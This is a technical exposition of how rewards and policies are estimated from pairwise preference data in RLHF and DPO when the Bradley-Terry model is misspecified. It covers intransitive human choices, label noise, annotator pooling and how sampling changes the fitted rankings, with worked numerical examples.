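# Estimating rewards and policies from preference data when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

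## Preference data, the Bradley-Terry model and the standard ways of fitting a policy

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and later learns from smaller sets of examples that developers choose to make its answers more useful. In part of this later training, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind people chose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer for a model to copy.

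A comparison only records a choice, but training usually requires a number to maximise. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, to turn choices into numbers. It gives each response one hidden score, and the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one response over the other.

### One record of data

Each preference record consists of a prompt X, two responses Y₁ and Y₂, and a label Z. In the textbook setting, one language model produces both responses independently. Researchers call a model in this role a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. The policy that generated the labelled responses is the reference policy, π_ref. An annotator reads the prompt and both responses, and Z is 1 if they prefer the first response and 0 if they prefer the second.

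The labels are drawn from the preference function p\*(x, y, y'), the true probability that people prefer response y to response y' for prompt x. Swapping the responses changes p\* to 1 − p\*, but p\* can otherwise be any probability for any pair. If annotators disagree, p\* is an average over the people who did the labelling.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt was a question about who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answered "Jacob Zuma"; GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, so Z = 0 when the Flan-T5 answer is placed first. This example already departs from the textbook setting because two different models wrote the answers.

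Two methods use this record but code its label in opposite directions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO).

| | Convention throughout | VRPO paper | DRPO paper |
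|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 means | first response wins | second response wins | first response wins |
| Preference function | p\*(x, y, y'): y beats y' | p\*(x, y, y'): y' beats y | g\*(x, y, y'): y beats y' |

### The Bradley-Terry model

The model assumes that a reward function r\*(x, y) exists such that

p\*(x, y, y') = σ(r\*(x, y) − r\*(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps, and so the probabilities, unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

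The Bradley-Terry assumption is strong because reward gaps add up. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.73, the model implies that they prefer A to C with probability 0.88. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs, each with its own preference probability, but the model has only nine free gaps to fit them.

One justification for the Bradley-Terry model treats choice as a noisy measurement of utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who assigns a utility to each option, adds random noise, and picks the option with the higher total. Gumbel noise yields exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Other assumptions lead to other link functions, which convert a reward gap into a probability. Under the linear link, for instance, a gap of 1 makes the choice certain. Some researchers also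 multiply the gap by a rationality coefficient, which is higher for more reliable annotators, though comparisons alone cannot separate this coefficient from the scale of the rewards. Another variant assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. A gap of 1 then gives a 0.71 probability of choosing the higher-reward option, and no gap gives more than 0.95.

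### Fitting a reward to the labels

In practice r\* is unknown, and the developer chooses a family of reward functions r_θ, with adjustable parameters θ. Each member implies a preference probability p_θ(x, y, y') = σ(r_θ(x, y) − r_θ(x, y')). Under that member, the probability of the observed label is p_θ when Z = 1 and 1 − p_θ when Z = 0. Multiplying over n independent records gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and dividing by n gives the cross-entropy loss:

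L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ [ Z log p_θ(X, Y₁, Y₂) + (1 − Z) log(1 − p_θ(X, Y₁, Y₂)) ].

Minimising L means choosing the θ that makes the observed labels most probable. When the fitted gap is 1 in favour of the first response, a label for the first response adds 0.31 to the sum and a label for the second adds 1.31.

Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, estimating the weights becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The features can come from the language model's internal representation, which has 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA 7B. More often, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons.

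### From a reward to a policy

Maximising the fitted reward directly tends to go badly. The reward model has seen only responses like those in its training data, and a policy that moves far from them can collect high scores for text that people would dislike. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and over responses from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β > 0 sets its weight.

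This problem has an exact solution if π may be any distribution at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / C(x),

where C(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt and rearranging leaves −β KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log C(x). The last term does not involve π, and a divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is π = π_r. The solution takes the reference policy and tilts it towards responses with high reward. Suppose two responses are equally likely under π_ref and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1 the better response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, about 22,000 times.

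The formula alone does not give a usable model, because C(x) is a sum over every possible response. Two standard methods avoid this problem.

The two-stage route fits a reward model first, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy. The most common algorithm for the second step has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). The current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. PPO also trains a second network, called the critic or value function, to predict the reward, which makes the updates less noisy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the critic. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The *DeepSeek-V3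 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full formula. PPO and GRPO both treat the fitted reward as correct, so errors in it carry over to the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log C(x).

Any policy therefore implies a reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward term β log C(x) cancels. What remains is

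p_θ(x, y, y') = σ( β log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − β log[π_θ(y' | x) / π_ref(y' | x)] ).

DPO substitutes this expression into the cross-entropy loss above and minimises that loss over θ, which now stands for the weights of the language model. There is no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate any text during training. The procedure is still a Bradley-Terry fit, with the policy's log-ratio to the reference policy in place of the reward.

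In theory, DPO and the two-stage route aim at the same policy. This equivalence assumes that π can be any distribution, but a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) base their criticism of DPO on this point in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

### Three ways the assumptions can fail

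A model is misspecified when the assumed family does not contain the true distribution. In preference learning, this can happen in three places.

The preference model may be wrong because people's choices depend on reward differences through a different link function from the assumed one, or because they don't depend on reward differences at all. The occasional random choices described earlier are an example of the first, milder case, in which a reward exists and only the link function is wrong. In the second case, there may be no reward that fits. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, and psychologists have recorded such cycles since the 1950s.

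The reward model can be wrong even when the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, because the true reward may lie outside the fitted family. For example, suppose short, medium and long answers, evenly spaced in length, have true rewards 0, 1 and 0, but the fitted reward must be linear in length. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the best line is flat. The fitted model then gives the medium answer a 0.50 probability of being preferred to the short one, when the true probability is 0.73.

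Researchers disagree on whether DPO is open to this failure. Xu et al. list it as robust to a misspecified reward model because it never estimates one separately. Gopalan et al. and Ye et al. treat the log-ratio as a reward model, which can be wrong like any other. The derivation supports the second view, because DPO with a limited policy class can represent only a limited set of rewards.

The reference policy, π_ref, may not be the model that generated the labelled responses, and with public data it often isn't. Rafailov and colleagues trained on Anthropic dialogues whose responses came from an unknown model, and on Reddit post summaries written by a model similar but not identical to their own. For the dialogues, they built a substitute by fine-tuning another model on the preferred responses. A model trained only on preferred responses will lean towards answers that people like, so it can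 only approximate the policy that wrote both the preferred and the rejected ones. Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the unknown policy from both responses in each pair.

How much this matters depends on how a method uses π_ref. The penalty keeps the learned policy close to π_ref, and a developer may choose any policy for that role. The Bradley-Terry likelihood takes the two responses as given, so DPO with a fully flexible policy class could still recover the reward gaps whatever the source of the responses, although the final policy would stay close to π_ref rather than to that source. With a limited policy class, changing π_ref also changes which rewards DPO can represent. VRPO and DRPO also use π_ref to describe where the data came from, so a wrong π_ref can distort the estimate itself.

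### Bias, variance and the error that stays

An estimate depends on which records happen to be in the dataset, so collecting the dataset again could give a different estimate. Bias is the average estimate over many such datasets minus the true value. Variance measures the spread of the estimates around their average. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimates and the true value, equals the variance plus the square of the bias. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the number of records grows.

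Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B, and we estimate this share by the fraction of annotators who choose A. The estimate has zero bias, and its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) falls from about 0.046 with 100 labels to 0.0046 with 10,000, so collecting more labels is enough to make it accurate.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7, and we fit a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of all three comparisons. The score differences A − B, B − C and C − A must sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and the best fit gives the three responses equal scores. The model then predicts 0.50 for every pair, which is wrong by 0.20. Even a million labels would not remove this error, because they only make the model's estimate of 0.50 more precise. The squared error is 0.04, about nineteen times the mean squared error of the observed share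 from just 100 labels of one pair.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove in general that, with unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the divergence between the true preference probabilities and the fitted ones. If the model family contains the true probabilities, minimising the loss brings this average to zero. Otherwise, its minimum is above zero and does not depend on the sample size.

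The parameter at this minimum is the best-fitting parameter, θ̄, which exists whether or not the model is true. In this literature, "bias" can mean either the bias of an estimate relative to θ̄ or the distance between the preferences θ̄ implies and people's actual preferences. Ye and colleagues measure the first, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n even when the model is wrong, while the second does not shrink as n grows. A method that lowers variance, such as VRPO with a known reference policy, gets closer to θ̄ with the same number of labels but does not change θ̄.

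## How far human comparisons depart from the Bradley-Terry model

The error that extra labels cannot remove is only as large as the gap between people's choices and the Bradley-Terry model. Ye and colleagues motivate VRPO partly with the claim that "human preferences are inherently intransitive". The psychological studies they cite, from 1954 and 1969, and the long debate that followed support a weaker claim.

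Transitivity comes in several strengths when choices are probabilistic. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than both, because the reward gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. If the first two probabilities are 0.73, the model predicts that people choose A over C with probability 0.88. A probability of 0.80 would depart from the model, even though it satisfies both transitivity conditions. Most of the psychological experiments tested only the weak condition, so they could rule out the Bradley-Terry model but do little to confirm it.

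### Cycles in one person's choices

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles, a to e, to produce cyclic preferences. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each successive gamble raised the probability by 1/24 and cut the payoff by 25 cents, so e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and choose the higher payoff, but to choose the better odds when the difference was large. Such a person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but prefers e to a.

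Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers fitted the intransitive pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity in their choices, and Tversky's statistical test rejected it for five. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these four figures imply that the participant would choose a over e 99.7% of the time, but the participant did so only 15% of the time.

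In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students for the main test. Of their triples, 31% formed cycles, compared with the 20% expected under weak stochastic transitivity.

Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles could occur at all, and wrote that his experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general. When 36 other students took a short version of the gamble test, 13 showed the cyclical pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the steps in probability between gambles were larger.

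*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) provides weaker support. May argued that utility theory cannot describe individuals' preferences in many economic situations, even approximately, but Tversky listed the study among seven that did not detect a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Such studies typically asked many people to make each comparison once and counted the cycles. These counts are hard to interpret because deciding the three comparisons among three options by coin toss also produces a cycle one time in four.

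Researchers have since disagreed even about Tversky's eight participants. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) found that his test used the wrong reference distribution. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the dispute and repeated the test with newer methods. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models account for the same data. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) instead tested the triangle inequalities, which hold when a person switches between several transitive rankings.

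| Analysis of Tversky's eight participants | Condition tested | Participants with evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | Weak stochastic transitivity | 5 |
| Iverson and Falmagne | Weak stochastic transitivity | 1 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | Weak stochastic transitivity | 3 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | Weak stochastic transitivity | 6 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | Triangle inequalities | 3 |
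| Regenwetter and colleagues | Triangle inequalities | 1 |

Replications have not settled the matter. Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without screening and collected 20 choices per pair for three sets of gambles. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequalities, in two of the three sets. Ranyard and colleagues summarised Bayesian analyses of four replications and reported strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for just over 20% of participants. That figure is not a population rate, because all four replications used gambles designed to produce cycles and at least one selected its participants.

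The triangle inequalities are also the wrong test for a reward model. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an academic who always meets a student at the nearest of three places: the alumni centre, the library or the coffee shop. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes, but each day's ranking is transitive. Over a term, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her choices are rational and satisfy the triangle inequalities, but no Bradley-Terry model can fit them because they form a cycle.

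### People who change their answer

Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that people answer inconsistently. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked participants the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier experiments. Others came in a row, and they told participants beforehand that the question would repeat. In their later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, they report that 71% of participants gave different answers even when the repetitions came in a row. These participants also tended to vary their answers when the repetitions were far apart.

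Changing tastes are unlikely to explain inconsistent answers when the same question is repeated immediately, and simple mistakes are not a very convincing explanation for so large a majority. Some participants may have wanted to mix their answers. This affects how to interpret a label, but inconsistency alone does not contradict the Bradley-Terry model, which already treats every choice as random. The model fails only if the choice probabilities do not follow the logistic function of a reward gap. Someone who deliberately splits their answers evenly whenever two options seem close, and otherwise always picks the better one, would violate the model.

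### Pooling people who each follow the model

Preference datasets combine labels from many annotators, and the Bradley-Terry model can be wrong for the combined data even if it describes each annotator correctly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a version of a paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. Three people each have transitive preferences over answers A, B and C, but two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

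The people in that example always make the same choice between two answers, but the same result can occur when each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose one annotator ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, and that each has a reward gap of 2 between neighbouring answers. The first and third annotators choose A over B with probability 0.88, and the second, who ranks B first and A last, does so with probability 0.02. The average is 0.59, and by symmetry B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

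Pooled preferences can depart from the Bradley-Terry model even when all annotators rank the answers in the same order. Suppose everyone ranks the answers A, B, C, but half of the annotators have reward gaps of 1 between neighbouring answers and the other half have gaps of 4. The pooled probability of preferring the higher-ranked answer is 0.86 for each neighbouring pair. From this, the Bradley-Terry model implies a probability of 0.97 for A over C, but the true pooled probability is 0.94. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of departure with the triangle-curl, which is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry model fits.

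Annotators differ in what they value, so pooling their choices gives a better reason to doubt the model than the gamble experiments do. This does not mean that majority cycles are common. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled choices across participants, including May's, and found significant violations of the triangle inequalities in four, about as many as would be expected by chance. But a pooled dataset can pass this test and still contain a cycle, as with the academic's meeting places.

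### Language-model preference data

Much of the recent work on cycles in this field studies the choices of language models, which now often judge other models' answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether models' choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. It finds significant violations for every combination of model and dataset, and no single ranking with independent noise could explain them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses LLaMA3 models as judges on the public preference datasets UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. It records a violation whenever the judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, and it varies the order of the answers so that a bias towards one position does not create false cycles. These results apply directly to datasets labelled by models, but they provide little evidence about human annotators, who may be inconsistent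 in other ways.

General preference models offer a more direct test on human labels. Such a model estimates the preference probability for a pair instead of scoring each response separately, so it can represent a cycle. Ye and colleagues suggest one by Zhang and colleagues (2024) as a possible auxiliary model for VRPO. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, notes that early models of this kind had to compare every pair to rank a set of candidates. It says that human feedback often contains cyclic patterns and cites Tversky for this, although Tversky studied people he had selected for their tendency to form cycles.

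If cycles are common in human labels, a general preference model should predict unseen labels better than a Bradley-Terry reward model, but accuracy is an insensitive measure of the difference. Wills and colleagues show that the best possible accuracy is the average of the larger of p\* and 1 − p\*, which a model can reach just by picking the more likely winner of each pair. In a cycle where each preference has probability 0.7, a general model can reach 70% accuracy, while any ranking must get one of the three pairs wrong and so reaches at most 57%. If such cycles made up 5% of the test comparisons, the general model would gain less than one percentage point overall. It would gain nothing where people's choices follow a consistent order but the Bradley-Terry probabilities are wrong, as with the decisive and less decisive annotators above.

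A higher score for the general model would not prove that cycles exist, because a network that takes both responses as input may just be better at detecting differences between them. A larger scoring model might achieve the same improvement. Comparing the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies would be more informative, but requires several labels for the same pair.

### Label noise

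Annotators also make mistakes, and mistakes can make the Bradley-Terry model fail even when everyone shares the same rewards. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, distinguish random flips from uncertainty. Their uncertainty model only rescales the reward gaps, as the rationality coefficient does, so the labels still follow a Bradley-Terry model. Random flips are different. If a label flips with probability ε, the observed preference probability becomes

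p_obs = (1 − ε) p\* + ε (1 − p\*) = ε + (1 − 2ε) p\*.

Suppose response A has a reward 2 higher than B, B has a reward 2 higher than C, and each choice is flipped with probability ε = 0.1. Without flips, people would choose A over B with probability 0.88, B over C with the same probability, and A over C with probability 0.98. Flips lower these probabilities to about 0.80 for the first two pairs and 0.89 for A over C. A Bradley-Terry model that matches the first two pairs predicts 0.94 for A over C, which is too high. Flips cap every probability at 0.90, so they reduce strong preferences the most. They don't change the order of the responses, so a researcher who looked only for cycles would not detect the problem.

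Randomly flipping fewer than half of the preference labels, on average, never reverses a majority preference, so enough data can still reveal the right order. Im and Li prove that for DPO and related methods, the error in ranking new pairs stays near zero for flip rates up to a little below one half, provided that the sample is large and the two types of example in their setting are well separated.

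Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) treats the observed labels as a mixture of the intended preference and several biases, such as a liking for longer answers. Suppose 70% of the labels are careful judgements, which favour a short answer over a long one 60% of the time, and the other 30% come from people who pick the longer answer 90% of the time. The short answer then wins only 45% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward will favour the long one. Afzali and colleagues add that developers rarely know the proportions of the mixture.

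Estimates of the noise in real datasets may include ordinary disagreement as well as mistakes. Im and Li cite work that puts the noise in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, a widely used set of human comparisons, above 25%. But if people split 75 to 25 on a pair, about a quarter of its labels will go against the majority even if nobody makes a mistake. Noise-robust variants of DPO, which correct the loss for an assumed flip rate, provide only indirect evidence of how many labels are wrong. If a flip rate of 0.1 works best on these data, that doesn't mean 10% of the labels are wrong, because the same correction also stops a model from becoming too confident.

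### What one label per pair cannot show

Suppose 80% of the labels would favour one response over another. This could be because everyone prefers that response but gives the wrong label one time in five, because 80% of people firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other, or because each person is slightly torn and chooses it 80% of the time. Two annotators drawn at random would agree 68% of the time in all three cases, so the agreement rate would not distinguish them, and a single label per pair would not be enough to estimate even the 80%.

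Cycles are also hard to identify from single labels. If people follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly and choose A over B and B over C, each with probability 0.80, about 7.5% of triples with one label per pair will form a cycle by chance. A dataset with only two responses to each prompt contains no triples. Each prompt then has one preference probability and one reward gap that the model can set freely, so a flexible enough Bradley-Terry model can match every probability in the data. Any failure appears only when someone adds a third response.

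Repeated labels from the same person help separate error from preference. *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2009) estimated the error rate for each choice from how often people reversed their own answer. Few participants repeated an intransitive pattern, and the data were consistent with everyone having transitive preferences.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences in a population requires rankings of three or more responses, and that pairwise comparisons are not enough. For example, if half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, the probability for every pair is 0.50. The same is true if all six possible rankings are equally common. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first would put B first.

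## What a Bradley-Terry fit estimates when preferences do not follow the model

A Bradley-Terry fit gives every response a score even when people's choices don't follow the model. In that case, the scores cannot reproduce all the preference probabilities, but they still have a definite meaning, which depends partly on how often annotators compared each pair.

### The best-fitting parameter

With unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss becomes an expectation:

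L̄(θ) = −E[ p\*(X, Y₁, Y₂) log p_θ(X, Y₁, Y₂) + (1 − p\*(X, Y₁, Y₂)) log(1 − p_θ(X, Y₁, Y₂)) ].

The expectation is over prompts and independent pairs of responses from the reference policy, as Ye and colleagues assume. The best-fitting parameter θ̄ is the value of θ that minimises L̄.

θ̄ depends on the preference function, on the family of rewards, and on the policy that wrote the responses. If the family contains the true preferences, the policy stops mattering, as long as it gives every response some probability, because θ̄ then reproduces p\* for every pair. Otherwise θ̄ is a compromise between pairs, and Pukdee and colleagues show that each pair's weight in it is the frequency with which the data contain that pair. A finite θ̄ may also fail to exist. If one response wins every comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss, so developers often add a penalty on large scores.

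Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 16 items. They built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting reward, one that followed the Bradley-Terry model and one that did not, and trained the same small neural network on samples from each. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error relative to the best-fitting reward fell from 0.24 to 0.10 when preferences followed the model and from 0.25 to 0.07 when they did not. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 when preferences followed the model, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 when they did not.

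### Why the fit ranks responses by win rate

The clearest case is a reward family that gives each response its own free score. For a single pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap is p_θ − p\*. The score of response y enters every pair that contains y, so at the minimum these differences must average to zero over its opponents. Writing r̄ for the best-fitting reward, this gives

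E[ p\*(x, y, Y') ] = E[ σ(r̄(x, y) − r̄(x, Y')) ], where Y' comes from π_ref(· | x).

The left side is the average win rate of y, the probability that people prefer it to a response from the reference policy. The right side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts. The two agree for every response, even if the model gets every individual pair wrong. When the opponent is also y, both sides count the comparison as 0.5.

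The right side of this equation is the same increasing function of r̄(x, y) for every response, because all responses are compared with the same mix of opponents. A response therefore has a higher fitted score exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a proof of this result for equally weighted comparisons and credits it to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. They connected the result to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the ranking stays the same when the fit includes a penalty on large scores.

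The result can fail if responses face different opponents. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) makes this point about leaderboards, where some pairs of models meet more often than others. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the two pairs appear equally often, and A never meets C. The fit ranks A above B because people usually prefer A to B. But B has the higher raw win rate, 65% against A's 60%, because half of B's comparisons are against C, which is weak.

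It can also fail if responses share parameters. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fitted model matches the average difference in each feature between winners and losers in the data. For example, if length is a feature and winning answers are on average 20 words longer than losing ones, the model also predicts an average difference of 20 words. But it need not match the win rate of any particular answer. DPO with a limited policy class has a similar problem, discussed in the next section.

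### One set of preferences, two rankings

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. B and C take the same approach, but C contains an obvious mistake, and A takes a different approach that divides annotators. Almost everyone prefers B to C, while opinions on A are close to even:

p\*(A, B) = 0.55, p\*(A, C) = 0.60, p\*(B, C) = 0.95.

These preferences contain no cycle. A majority prefers A to both other answers, and B to C.

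If the reference policy produces the three answers equally often, the average win rates are

- A: (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.550
- B: (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.633
- C: (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.317

so the fit must put B first. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the score of C to zero. Leaving out each answer's comparison with itself, the matching conditions become

σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A) = 1.15 and σ(r_B − r_A) + σ(r_B) = 1.40.

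The solution is r_A = 1.06 and r_B = 1.43, which puts B above A by about 0.37.

Now suppose the policy produces A and B 49% of the time each, and C only 2% of the time. The average win rates become 0.527 for A, 0.485 for B and 0.231 for C. The matching conditions give r_A = 1.32 and r_B = 1.15, so A is about 0.17 above B.

| | True value | Fit with equal sampling | Fit with rates 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 |
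|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A over B | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Probability of A over C | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Probability of B over C | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Score of A minus score of B | none exists | −0.37 | +0.17 |

With equal sampling, the fit is wrong by 0.14 on every pair, and the errors cancel in each answer's average. With unequal sampling, nearly all comparisons between different answers are A against B. The fit is almost exact for that pair and wrong by 0.19 on the other two pairs.

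The ranking depends only on how common C is. If C makes up a share c of the responses, the win rate of A minus that of B is 0.05(1 − c) − 0.35c = 0.05 − 0.40c. A comes first when C makes up less than 12.5% of the responses, and B comes first when C is more common than that, because B beats C much more often than A does.

A small change in scores can have a large effect on the policy. With β = 0.1, the tilt formula makes B about 42 times as likely as A with equal sampling, but makes A about five times as likely as B in the other case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that as the KL penalty weakens, RLHF moves all the probability to the response with the highest average win rate. With equal sampling, that response is B, even though 55% of people prefer A.

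Collecting new data from the updated policy can reverse the ranking too. Starting from equal sampling, a policy update with β = 0.5 produces A 31% of the time, B 65% and C 4%. If annotators then label pairs from this policy, a new fit puts A above B by about 0.14, even though their preferences have not changed. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study such repeated updates in general in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, and find that refitting the reward in each round does not guarantee that cycles become rarer in the data.

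Such reversals require a fairly strong departure from the model. Under strong stochastic transitivity, an answer that a majority prefers to another also does at least as well as that other answer against every third answer, so its average win rate is at least as high for any mix of opponents. The example violates this condition because people choose A over C with probability 0.60, well below the 0.95 for B over C, even though a majority prefers A to B. The condition holds in the earlier examples of random label flips and of annotators who agree on the ranking but differ in decisiveness, so a fit with free scores gets the order right there, and sampling changes only the size of the gaps between scores.

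Researchers can avoid this dependence on sampling by choosing the target before they fit anything. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards of language models. Its method estimates the preference probabilities with any machine-learning method, computes scores from them by a fixed formula, and corrects for errors in those estimates. One formula is the average win rate with equal weight on every opponent. Another fits scores to the log-odds, log[p\* / (1 − p\*)], by least squares. The fitted scores equal the Bradley-Terry scores when the model is true, but in the example they put B above A by 0.71 under either sampling scheme. Every pair must still have some chance of being compared, and estimates for rarely compared pairs will be noisy.

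### When a Bradley-Terry representation exists

The odds of one response beating another are p\* / (1 − p\*). Pukdee and colleagues prove that preferences have a Bradley-Terry representation exactly when each response can be assigned a positive strength so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of their strengths. The reward is the logarithm of the strength. In the example, the odds are 1.22 for A against B and 19 for B against C. Under the model, the odds for A against C would be 1.22 × 19 = 23.2, or a probability of 0.96, but the true odds are 1.5.

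They also describe a way of generating data that always satisfies the condition. For each prompt, one distribution, p₊, produces the winning response, and another, p₋, independently produces the losing one. The reward is then log[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]. A developer can arrange this by pairing answers from a good model with answers from a weak one. The fit will then describe the data correctly, but the reward will reflect any difference between the two models, including differences in length or style that people do not care about.

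Pukdee and colleagues suggest using this independence as a diagnostic. For instance, if someone produced the winning response by editing the losing one, the two are strongly dependent and the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong. But dependence alone is weak evidence, because ordinary Bradley-Terry data also violate independence. Suppose a policy produces a good and a bad answer equally often, and people choose the good one 95% of the time when they see both. Half of all records pair the good answer with the bad one, so the good answer beats the bad one in 47.5% of all records. Independence would require 52.6%, yet a Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences perfectly because there are only two answers.

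### Measuring the departure with triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues turn the condition on odds into a measure of how far preferences are from the model. Let f\*(x, y, y') be the log-odds that people prefer y to y'. For three responses, they define the curl as

f\*(x, y₁, y₂) + f\*(x, y₂, y₃) + f\*(x, y₃, y₁).

If the log-odds are differences between scores, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if the curl is zero for every three responses, we can choose any response y₀ as a baseline and define the score of y as f\*(x, y, y₀). The differences between these scores equal all the log-odds.

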